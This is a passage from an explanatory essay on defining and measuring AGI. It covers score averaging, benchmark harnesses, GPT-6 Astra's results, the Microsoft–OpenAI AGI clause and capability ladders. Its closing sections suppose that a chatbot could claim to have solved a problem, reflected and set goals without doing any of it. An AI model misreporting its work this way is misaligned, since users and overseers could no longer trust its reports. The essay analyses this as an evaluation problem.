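The scores are also old. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues judged a score of 100 unlikely within a year. That year has passed, but the page has no newer total to check the forecast against. The 57 per cent score is for last year's model, so it doesn't show how close current models are to AGI.

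### What an average hides

A machine that scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on storing memories has an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent, but it would start every working day with no memory of the one before. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to warn that a total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability.

The geometric mean gives the same machine a score of zero, because it multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and one of those scores is zero. This reflects the idea that strengths elsewhere cannot make up for some weaknesses, but it makes the result too sensitive to small changes near zero. If the machine's memory score rose from 0 to 1 per cent, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63 per cent, although the machine would still forget almost everything.

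Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. Both averages belong to a family called generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati calculates M for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average. This gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent and GPT-4 about 7. The imaginary machine with no memory would get about 38.

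Zeros cause trouble in these calculations, so Fourati replaces each of them with one millionth. That is why GPT-5's geometric mean comes out at 16 per cent and not 0. The choice of a millionth has no deep justification, and it matters a great deal here. A floor of one billionth would have given GPT-5 about 8 per cent, and a floor of one hundredth about 39. The averaged score is much steadier, and removing the floor altogether would lower it only from 24 to about 22 per cent. (Fourati also starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point more than the published total.)

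Fourati argues that 24 per cent is closer to the truth than 58 because it resembles GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a unit and one could find another benchmark with a score near almost any number. A better argument for the measure is that human abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning uses working memory, and learning requires storing what has been learned. But that argument supports penalising gaps in general, and doesn't justify the particular range from −1 to 1.

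The choice among these averages does not affect whether a system counts as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a system qualifies only with full marks on all ten abilities, and every mean is then 100 per cent. The choice affects only how close an incomplete system scores to AGI, and the right score depends on what the system is for. A machine without long-term memory could translate very well but manage an office badly, so no choice of p gives a single score that is right for both uses.

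### A profile instead of a score

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 avoids the averaging problem by giving no overall score. Legg is one of its authors, and it takes nearly the opposite approach to his formula of 2007. The formula was meant to cover any possible agent without reference to human beings, whereas the new framework measures a machine against people throughout. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties:

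- perception, taking in information through images, sound or text
- generation, producing text, speech or actions
- attention, focusing on what matters
- learning, gaining new knowledge and skills
- memory, keeping information over time
- reasoning, drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching approach
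- problem solving, which combines several of these within a subject
- social cognition, understanding people and responding suitably

Evaluators would first give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The resulting profile might place the system at the 95th percentile for memory and the 20th for social cognition.

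This gives "human-level" a more definite meaning than Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult, because it shows how many actual people a machine beats. The framework also covers learning and metacognition directly, which the ten-ability score barely does. But it is still a proposal. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say several faculties lack good tests. They launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes to fill the five biggest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

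It also leaves open how high a profile must be. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are positively correlated in people, so the real share must be higher, but still well below half. Most people would therefore fail this standard, even though it sounds average, and a threshold at the 99th percentile for every faculty would exclude nearly everyone. Either threshold may be a reasonable target for a machine, but it would be wrong to describe meeting it as matching an ordinary person.

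### Tests built for people

Both frameworks assume that a task measures the same ability in a machine as it does in a person. Legg and Hutter had already given a reason to doubt this in 2007, which is that some IQ tests ask people to remember digits or do sums, tasks that are trivial for a computer. A person who can repeat nine digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which in people tends to go with good reasoning. We can't infer anything about a pocket calculator's reasoning from its ability to store nine digits.

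Factor analysis groups tests by how scores vary among people, who share much the same kind of brain. Language models developed differently, so their abilities may group differently. GPT-5's profile suggests this, because it combines strengths and weaknesses that seldom occur together in people. The human categories can still be a useful checklist, but we cannot assume that a high score on one item implies the related abilities it would imply in a person.

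Machines can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. People can read a word letter by letter, but a language model usually receives text in chunks that can be whole words. A question about a missing letter may therefore test how the software splits words more than it tests reading. Similarly, rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a rat that fails to learn one in a visual test may still be able to learn it by smell.

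Tools create the opposite risk. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its searching rather than its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and describe some workarounds as "capability contortions". Their main example is feeding a model an enormous amount of text with every request, which they think hides its inability to store new memories. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, assess what the whole system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so.

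Whether a model that keeps good notes has a memory therefore depends on the framework. The second approach seems better for a definition of AGI, because people also rely on diaries, and a colleague who never forgets a meeting is just as useful if she writes the date down. But the test then has to be hard enough that a poor substitute for memory would fail it. A system with a notes file can easily recall an address after an hour, but without something that functions as memory, it would find it much harder to work on one project for a month and notice when something from the first week becomes relevant.

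Even a well-designed task needs a check against something outside the test. IQ tests gained some trust because children's scores predicted how well they would do at school. Burnell and colleagues expect weak planning to cause problems in long projects and weak social understanding to do so in dealings with people, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to show such links for machines. Researchers could test many different systems on the ten faculties, then see whether their profiles predict which ones cope with unfamiliar jobs. If they don't, a machine could match the human profile on every faculty and still be unable to do what people with that profile can do.

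## Why can the same system pass one definition and fail another?

A machine could learn new games faster than people do and still be bad at accounting. It would meet a definition of AGI based on speed of learning and fail one based on paid work, and both verdicts would be correct. GPT-6 Astra is a good system to test the definitions on because so many of its results are public. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives about forty benchmark scores, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

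| What the definition requires | Published evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beating most adults at many hard mental tasks | 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier; 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions | Met |
| Passing for a person in conversation | None for Astra, only for earlier GPT models | No evidence |
| Outperforming people at most paid work | 41.4% on AutomationBench; no score on the Remote Labor Index | Not shown |
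| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Formalised a proof, which bears on one task | Undecided |
| A high score on Legg and Hutter's formula | None, because nobody can calculate the score | No verdict possible |
| Learning new skills as efficiently as a person | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Met for one kind of game, in one harness |
| Full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | None | No evidence |
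| A high human percentile on Google DeepMind's ten faculties | None | No evidence |

Several of these verdicts are missing only because nobody has published the test. Jones and Bergen needed fewer than 300 interrogators for their Turing test, so repeating it with Astra would not take a huge effort.

It is harder to tell whether the system meets the paid-work definition. OpenAI doesn't give a human score for AutomationBench, so the 41.4 per cent score could be better or worse than a competent office worker's. Scores can also vary between versions of a test. OpenAI reports 59.3 per cent for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, while Snorkel AI's version 1.1 gave 42.6 per cent.

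Two people could also agree on what Astra does and still grade it differently. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of its work. Burnell and colleagues would count this as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might not, and if they gave Astra a zero for storing memories, that score alone would make it fail their definition.

### The same games with two scores

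Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, on the day of the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness. The games were the same, but Astra could remember more in the Provider Adapter harness.

In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. It wrote them in its own terse shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

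Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

TNW's headline goes too far, though. The harness helped Astra a great deal, but it can't explain the whole result. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same kind of harness tripled the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Those scores had been very low, and even tripled they were far below 99.9 per cent.

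The popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which appear side by side in OpenAI's results table, is misleading because the scores came from different harnesses. TNW notes that Sol's came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember their reasoning between moves. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it left out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize admits that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

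But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, but most skills people learn have neither. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not fully do.

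### An argument in *Nature*

Seven months before the launch, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that machines had already reached human-level intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). According to Erika Johnson of the same university, they relied on an ordinary idea of general intelligence, which is competence in many areas with more than superficial ability in them. By this definition, every person is generally intelligent, although no one is perfect or can do everything. It doesn't require a body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

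They then proposed judging machines as we judge one another, by increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, the second is expert work such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the top tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argued that language models had reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the top one, so if individual people have general intelligence, these models have it too.

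*Nature* later published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, which they expanded online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* starts from the older meaning of AGI, flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under tidy conditions, that companies train their models to do well on them, and that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do this with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

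The two sides agree on most of the test results but disagree about whether evidence that is good enough for a person is also good enough for a machine. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the essay's claim to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of.

A functionalist can still doubt that doing well on one test shows general ability. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine, so an olympiad medal is stronger evidence of general ability in a teenager than in a model that gave the same answers.

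The reply is right on this point, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues overstate it when they write that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into the processes behind it. Their own best evidence is behavioural. In a study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers. The researchers found this difference by observing behaviour in harder cases, which is a reason to keep relying on behaviour and to test more kinds of it.

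Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but the gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on how capable it is.

*Turing cycles* (2026) raises a different objection, that the original essay slips from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. A ten-year-old has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, but she wouldn't outperform adults at most economically valuable work. Similarly, Chen and colleagues could be right about today's models even if those models fail OpenAI's definition of AGI.

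### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a way to assess the definitions themselves. The framework, called DAF-AGI, sorts them into five families by what each counts as an achievement, then scores an example of each family on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance or the tasks truly new to the system
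- whether it is clear about the role of autonomy
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time

| What counts as an achievement | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better than people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing human labour | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
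| A place on a scale of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a human profile of abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that AGI shouldn't have a threshold, gets a low score for testability and no other scores. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the scores, because a total would hide the differences between definitions.

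Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to a common argument, that AI systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only the loosest family of definitions, which requires doing better than people at tasks, could support that conclusion. The argument uses the psychologists' standard of a well-educated adult but omits their requirement that a system match that adult across the whole range of abilities.

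The evidence for this trial came from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles, and OpenAI now reports 95.0 per cent for Astra on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone repeating the trial today would have to reconsider the verdict on learning efficiency, but the point about the missing requirement would still hold.

The marks are one person's opinion, because Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring. Aguilera Briones says that independent scorers still need to try the framework. They might well disagree. Learning efficiency gets a high mark for testability, yet competent people assessing Astra can defend either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent until somebody fixes the harness. The ten abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues also get a high mark, although that group expects graders'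 estimates to differ.

The most useful part of DAF-AGI may be its unscored audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, who can check or appeal against that decision, and who may change the rule. A financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong, but people should know about it before they use the definition as a public standard.

### What mathematics can and cannot rule out

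Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, approaches the same disagreement with mathematics. The paper measures a system's generality by its average performance:

G(A) = average of Π(τ, A) over tasks τ drawn from μ

A is the system and τ is a task. Π is how well A does on that task within fixed limits on time, computing and other resources. μ, the task distribution, specifies how often each kind of task comes up.

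Changing μ can change the verdict even if the system stays the same. Suppose 80 per cent of the tasks are like FrontierMath's hardest tier and 20 per cent are like AutomationBench. Astra's average would be about 86 per cent. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 53 per cent, so with a pass mark of 70 per cent, Astra would count as general in the first case but not the second. The two tests don't share a unit, so these averages are only an illustration. Majumdar concludes that the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless the tasks are specified.

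Majumdar also shows that a very small change in the tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. Replacing one task in a hundred can move the average by at most one point, so it only threatens a system close to the pass mark. Slightly rewording every task is riskier, because a system that relied on the original wording might fail them all. Such collapses are mathematically possible, but testing is needed to find out whether a particular system has that weakness.

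Majumdar shows that any computer program for certifying AGI must sometimes make a mistake or leave a case undecided. The argument is like that of Rice's theorem. Rice proved that no program can examine the code of every possible program and always determine correctly whether it behaves in some specified way. Majumdar adds that a system can't perfectly certify itself either.

An examiner can still gather good evidence about one system without a method that works for every possible program. A time limit ensures that each test ends, even if the program would have kept running. Suppose the examiner draws 300 tasks at random from a specified collection that the system hasn't seen, and the system completes them all. A system that failed one task in a hundred would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing that. The examiner can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per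 cent, though she hasn't proved it. This conclusion applies only to that collection, so somebody still has to decide which tasks to include in it.

### A definition with money attached

For several years the meaning of AGI also affected a large contract. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights only to what the companies called "pre-AGI" technology. In 2023 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI.

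The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report in The Information that the companies privately agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. Under the reported agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This threshold is easier to apply than the charter's phrase, though someone would still have to estimate what a system could earn. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a very profitable advertising system might qualify while a highly intelligent system that OpenAI gave away might not.

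An early declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, while a late one would have let Microsoft keep its rights for longer. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI judge itself, but its independence can't settle the matter if the experts disagree about the definition.

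The panel's role in those payments lasted only six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took it to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same. So when Brockman welcomed the AGI era that September, the payments no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

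### Should people stop using the word?

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the disputed term "AGI" with dates, and some people want everyone else to drop it too. They argue that disagreements about AGI are partly about which abilities people value, so more test results won't end them. Aguilera Briones describes a more cynical version of this view, that the term helps raise money but has no clear meaning. *Turing cycles* likewise objects more to the question of whether AI has general intelligence than to any particular answer.

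Dropping the term "AGI" would often help. A hospital deciding whether to use Astra needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes with patients' records, and knowing whether it is AGI would add almost nothing. A regulator could set rules for systems that can break into computer networks without first deciding whether they are generally intelligent.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied that a vague boundary looks vaguer as one approaches it. A forest's edge looks clear from an aeroplane, but someone walking towards it passes a few scattered trees, then more, and can't say which step took her into the forest. She could still have told from the air that there was a forest ahead. Similarly, nobody needed a precise definition to see that the chess computer Deep Blue wasn't AGI. Astra meets some definitions and not others partly because it can do so much more than Deep Blue.

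Irving's reply is a good defence of using the term "AGI" for forecasts and broad comparisons. It doesn't show that AGI is close, because people would also disagree if companies had just started using the term more loosely. It also doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether a particular system qualifies, because a contract or a law needs a definite threshold even if systems approach AGI gradually.

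## What does a capability ladder assume?

A contract may need a single threshold, but people who want to follow gradual progress often prefer a capability ladder, an ordered series of levels in which each should require more ability than the one below. Engineers describe self-driving cars this way, from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself in any conditions. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed a similar ladder for AGI in *Position* (2024).

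### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The framework grades a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it can do that well).

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
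| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system gets the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches what most people have meant by AGI.

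The word "skilled" makes the Competent AGI level much harder to reach than it sounds. Evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults fluent and literate in English, its Korean with that of Korean speakers, and its contracts with those of people who can draft one. An ordinary adult has never learned most of these skills, so she would fall below the median on most tasks. A Competent AGI would therefore have a wider range of skills than any human.

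Level 1 also covers a wide range, from just above a beginner to just below the median skilled adult, so a system could improve a lot without changing level.

Morris and colleagues want evaluators to judge "capabilities, not processes". A system doesn't have to think as people do, understand what it is doing or be conscious, because researchers have no agreed way to check for those things, though the paper adds that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings might change this. But they still require metacognition that shows up in behaviour, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

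Suppose two systems each receive 100 tax questions, and each can answer 70 correctly. One answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong. The other answers the 70 it can do and refers the remaining 30 to an accountant. The second system is more useful, and we can measure the difference by counting wrong answers, without asking either system to assess its own abilities. An evaluator would still have to vary the questions, in case the second system was just referring all the long ones.

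The framework grades autonomy separately, on a scale that runs from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally an agent that works by itself. Greater ability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people decide which level to use. A hospital could buy an Expert-level system and use it only as a consultant. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI.

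Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, but companies haven't waited for those levels. OpenAI, for example, already describes its agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). So the autonomy a company gives its product is weak evidence of how capable the product is.

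The framework's main gap is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark and declined to say what proportion of tasks a system must pass. They expected the proportion to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. So nobody can use the framework alone to decide whether Astra has reached Competent. Two evaluators might agree on Astra's percentile for every task and still disagree about its level, because one requires success on 80 per cent of tasks and the other on 95.

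### Other ladders

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had its own ladder of five stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which can solve problems as well as people
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can help with invention
5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation

Each of OpenAI's stages names a different activity, whereas Google DeepMind's levels describe how well a system does the same activities. AlphaFold has helped scientists make discoveries without being able to hold a conversation, so a system need not develop these abilities in OpenAI's order, though that order is plausible for a company that starts with a chatbot and keeps adding to it. The stages also have no cut-offs, so it is unclear how much a system must contribute to an invention to count as an innovator.

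In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use five degrees of generality. A system at the first degree can do one task, such as playing a single game. The next four degrees require a family of related tasks, several different domains, most domains of human thought, and finally all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy, complexity of goals and power to affect the world separately. They warn that full autonomy, the top of its scale, is undesirable unless people can contain the system and trust its aims.

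The most detailed ladder is the Autonomous AI scale, or AAI. It has five levels, from AAI-0 for fixed automation to AAI-4 for full AGI. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, objects that ladders with grades such as "reasoners" and "organizations" describe progress without measuring it. The scale instead scores a system on ten abilities, including planning, memory and coordination with other agents, and combines them into an index. It also measures how fast the system improves itself:

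κ = change in the index / resources spent

If a system spends $1,000 improving itself and its index rises from 0.50 to 0.53, its κ (kappa) is 0.03 per $1,000.

Chojecki measures self-improvement by testing the system rather than relying on its own account of its progress. In one example, an agent builds a new search index, and its score on a held-out test rises from 0.78 to 0.84. An unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so the agent gets credit for only 0.04. Evaluators then switch off the new index to see whether the gain disappears. This is a good way to test self-improvement because an agent that only claimed to have improved would get no credit.

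It is less clear that AGI should require self-improvement. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, December 2025) requires a system at the AGI level to keep improving itself across a wide variety of tests. A machine that did every job as well as an expert but never changed would fail. So would a machine with perfect scores on every test, since its scores couldn't rise. The earlier paper partly deals with this by stretching the scale near the top. Neither paper tests a real system against the levels, so we don't know how the scale would work in practice.

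### Four assumptions

Anyone who puts systems on a single ladder assumes four things:

1. The levels measure more or less of the same thing.
2. They come in the same order for every system.
3. There is a good reason for each cut-off.
4. A system that passes one level would also pass all the levels below it.

The cut-offs are often the easiest part to question. Google DeepMind's percentiles are easy to understand, but Morris and colleagues don't show that anything special happens at the 90th percentile and not at the 85th. They expect job losses to become a serious risk around the Expert level, and evidence that employers usually start replacing people at about that point would be a good justification for the cut-off. Chojecki sets planning thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the three highest levels, but these are defaults that people in each field may tighten.

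The order of the levels is harder to justify, because machines don't develop the way children do. In 2009 a group of researchers including Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach met in Tennessee to plan a route to AGI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, by Adams, Arel and colleagues, explains that a technology roadmap usually shows one sequence of milestones, but the group chose a map with several possible routes because different approaches to AGI started from different places. They based the map's layout on child development. Infants learn to reach for objects years before they can reason about hypothetical events, but a language model can reason about hypothetical events without ever having reached for an object.

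Chojecki's two papers also place self-improvement at different levels. In the November version, a system must be improving itself to reach AAI-2, two levels below AGI. In the December version, AAI-2 describes a capable assistant with a short memory, and self-improvement appears only at AAI-4. Chojecki moved the ability up two levels in less than a month, which suggests that it has no obvious place on the ladder.

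A designer can make the fourth assumption true by definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do this at the top level of their scale for goal complexity, which requires an agent to generate its own goals and do everything the lower levels require. This is a sensible rule, but evaluators then have to test the lower levels too, because an agent that can choose its own goals may still be unable to break a difficult project into steps.

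### Testing the order

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman developed a way to check whether a set of questions forms a ladder. In a ladder, anyone who passes a hard question also passes the easier ones, so we can work out from the number of passes exactly which questions a person passed. High-jump heights form a ladder because anyone who can clear 1.5 metres can also clear 1.2 metres, but questions about capital cities don't, because someone who knows the capital of Mongolia may not know the capital of Peru.

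We can try this on AI systems using the ratings Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to the Go program AlphaGo, two chatbots and a self-driving car. Suppose somebody builds a three-level ladder from their scales: doing most tasks independently, working across several domains, and handling complex goals.

| System | Independent | Several domains | Complex goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Pass | Fail | Fail |
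| ChatGPT-3.5 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Waymo car | Pass | Fail | Pass |

On a perfect ladder, no row would have a pass to the right of a fail. ChatGPT-3.5 and the Waymo car break this rule, and changing one result in each of their rows would fix it. Two of the twelve results are therefore out of order, and Guttman's measure, called reproducibility, is:

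1 − 2/12 = 0.83

Researchers customarily ask for at least 0.90, so this ladder fails.

Swapping the last two columns would leave only ChatGPT-3.5 out of order and raise the figure to 0.92, which passes. But the swap would fit the order to these four systems, so the higher figure wouldn't show that the next system will follow it.

Even 0.90 is a weak standard for a ladder this short. Three levels allow eight patterns of passes and fails, of which four are already in order and the other four each need only one change to put them in order. If coin tosses decided every result, the average reproducibility would be 0.83, the same as in the table. Four systems graded by coin toss would score above 0.90 about 31 per cent of the time. A convincing test would need many more systems, preferably more levels, and an order the designers chose before they saw the results.

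### Is there one dimension?

The same ratings show why one dimension may not be enough. The Waymo car has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but a much narrower range, so neither is simply higher on the ladder. GPT-5's profile is also uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. But a few uneven profiles are weak evidence against a single dimension. Some people are brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at remembering names, yet psychologists still find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

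Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same tendency in language models. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58 per cent of the scores were missing. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among models. If one combination captured all of the variation, we could place the models on a single scale without losing information.

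The five main tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Among the 19 models with scores on all five, one combination of the scores accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people. Some of this apparent support for a single dimension comes from newer models tending to be better at everything, which makes the test scores rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the models' figure fell to 77 per cent.

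The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing two generations of models. One combination captured 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven released between April and September 2024. He thinks this happened because companies had all been enlarging the same kind of model and then began to specialise. That may be right, but seven models per generation is a very small sample. He also looked for a second dimension but could not confirm one statistically.

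Krakauer goes further and argues that progress in one ability now comes partly at the expense of others. After he subtracted the general component, the remaining correlations between tests were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But the subtraction alone would produce a similar figure, because once a model's overall level is removed, its scores above that level must roughly cancel out those below it. With five tests of about equal weight, the average correlation will be around −0.25 even if no ability harms another. The correlations between particular tests may still be informative. For example, models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level also tended to be unusually good at advanced science.

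Krakauer's results are fairly good evidence that one dimension accounted for most of the differences among language models on these five tests. They are much weaker evidence for a ladder of general intelligence, because none of the tests covers long-term memory or a month-long project. The comparison between generations also ends two years before Astra.

Even if capability lay on a single dimension, that wouldn't determine where one level ends and the next begins. People's heights lie on one dimension, but there is no natural point at which a person becomes tall.

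### An illustrative ladder

It is easy to build a ladder out of the things that most impress people in conversation with a machine. Here is an invented one:

1. The system reports resolving a problem.
2. It reflects on its reasoning.
3. It sets its own goals.

This ladder has trouble meeting all four assumptions, though there are reasons to take it seriously. Goertzel and Pennachin included self-understanding in their early definition of AGI, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put generating goals at the top of one of their scales. Each level also sounds harder than the one before.

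The levels don't obviously measure the same thing. A chess program that announces checkmate in five moves has correctly reported solving a problem, but making it better at chess would not bring it any closer to choosing its own goals.

Human development doesn't follow this order either. A baby who crawls after a toy unprompted has set her own goal, which meets the top level. She does this long before she can report a solution or examine her reasoning, as the two levels below require.

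The ladder also lacks cut-offs. A program that picks a random number and counts up to it has, in a minimal sense, set itself a goal. Most people would say this isn't enough, but the ladder doesn't specify how difficult, useful or original a goal has to be, or whether the reported solution has to be correct.

The biggest problem is that a chatbot could appear to pass all three levels by writing one paragraph, without having done anything the paragraph describes. It could write that it solved the problem, noticed and fixed a mistake on the way, and would next like to explore a more general version.

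A good result on Guttman's test wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose weak models can write a convincing claim of success, better ones can also write convincing reflections, and only the best can also write convincing goals. Every system would then fit the order, and reproducibility would be 1, but the ladder would be measuring how well models write about thinking.

Google DeepMind's rule about capabilities suggests it would be better to replace each statement with something the system has to do. "Reflects on its reasoning" could become "asks for help on the questions it would otherwise get wrong", as in the tax example. The new level is narrower, and passing it wouldn't prove that the system reflects as a person does, but a system could no longer pass just by describing itself well.

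## What does a claim to have solved a problem prove?

The first level of the invented ladder requires only that a system report resolving a problem. The reliability of such a report depends partly on who makes it, since each source can be wrong for its own reasons. When someone asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet, the chatbot may report that the spreadsheet now works. A second model may grade the repair and approve it. The company may then announce that its chatbot can repair most spreadsheets.

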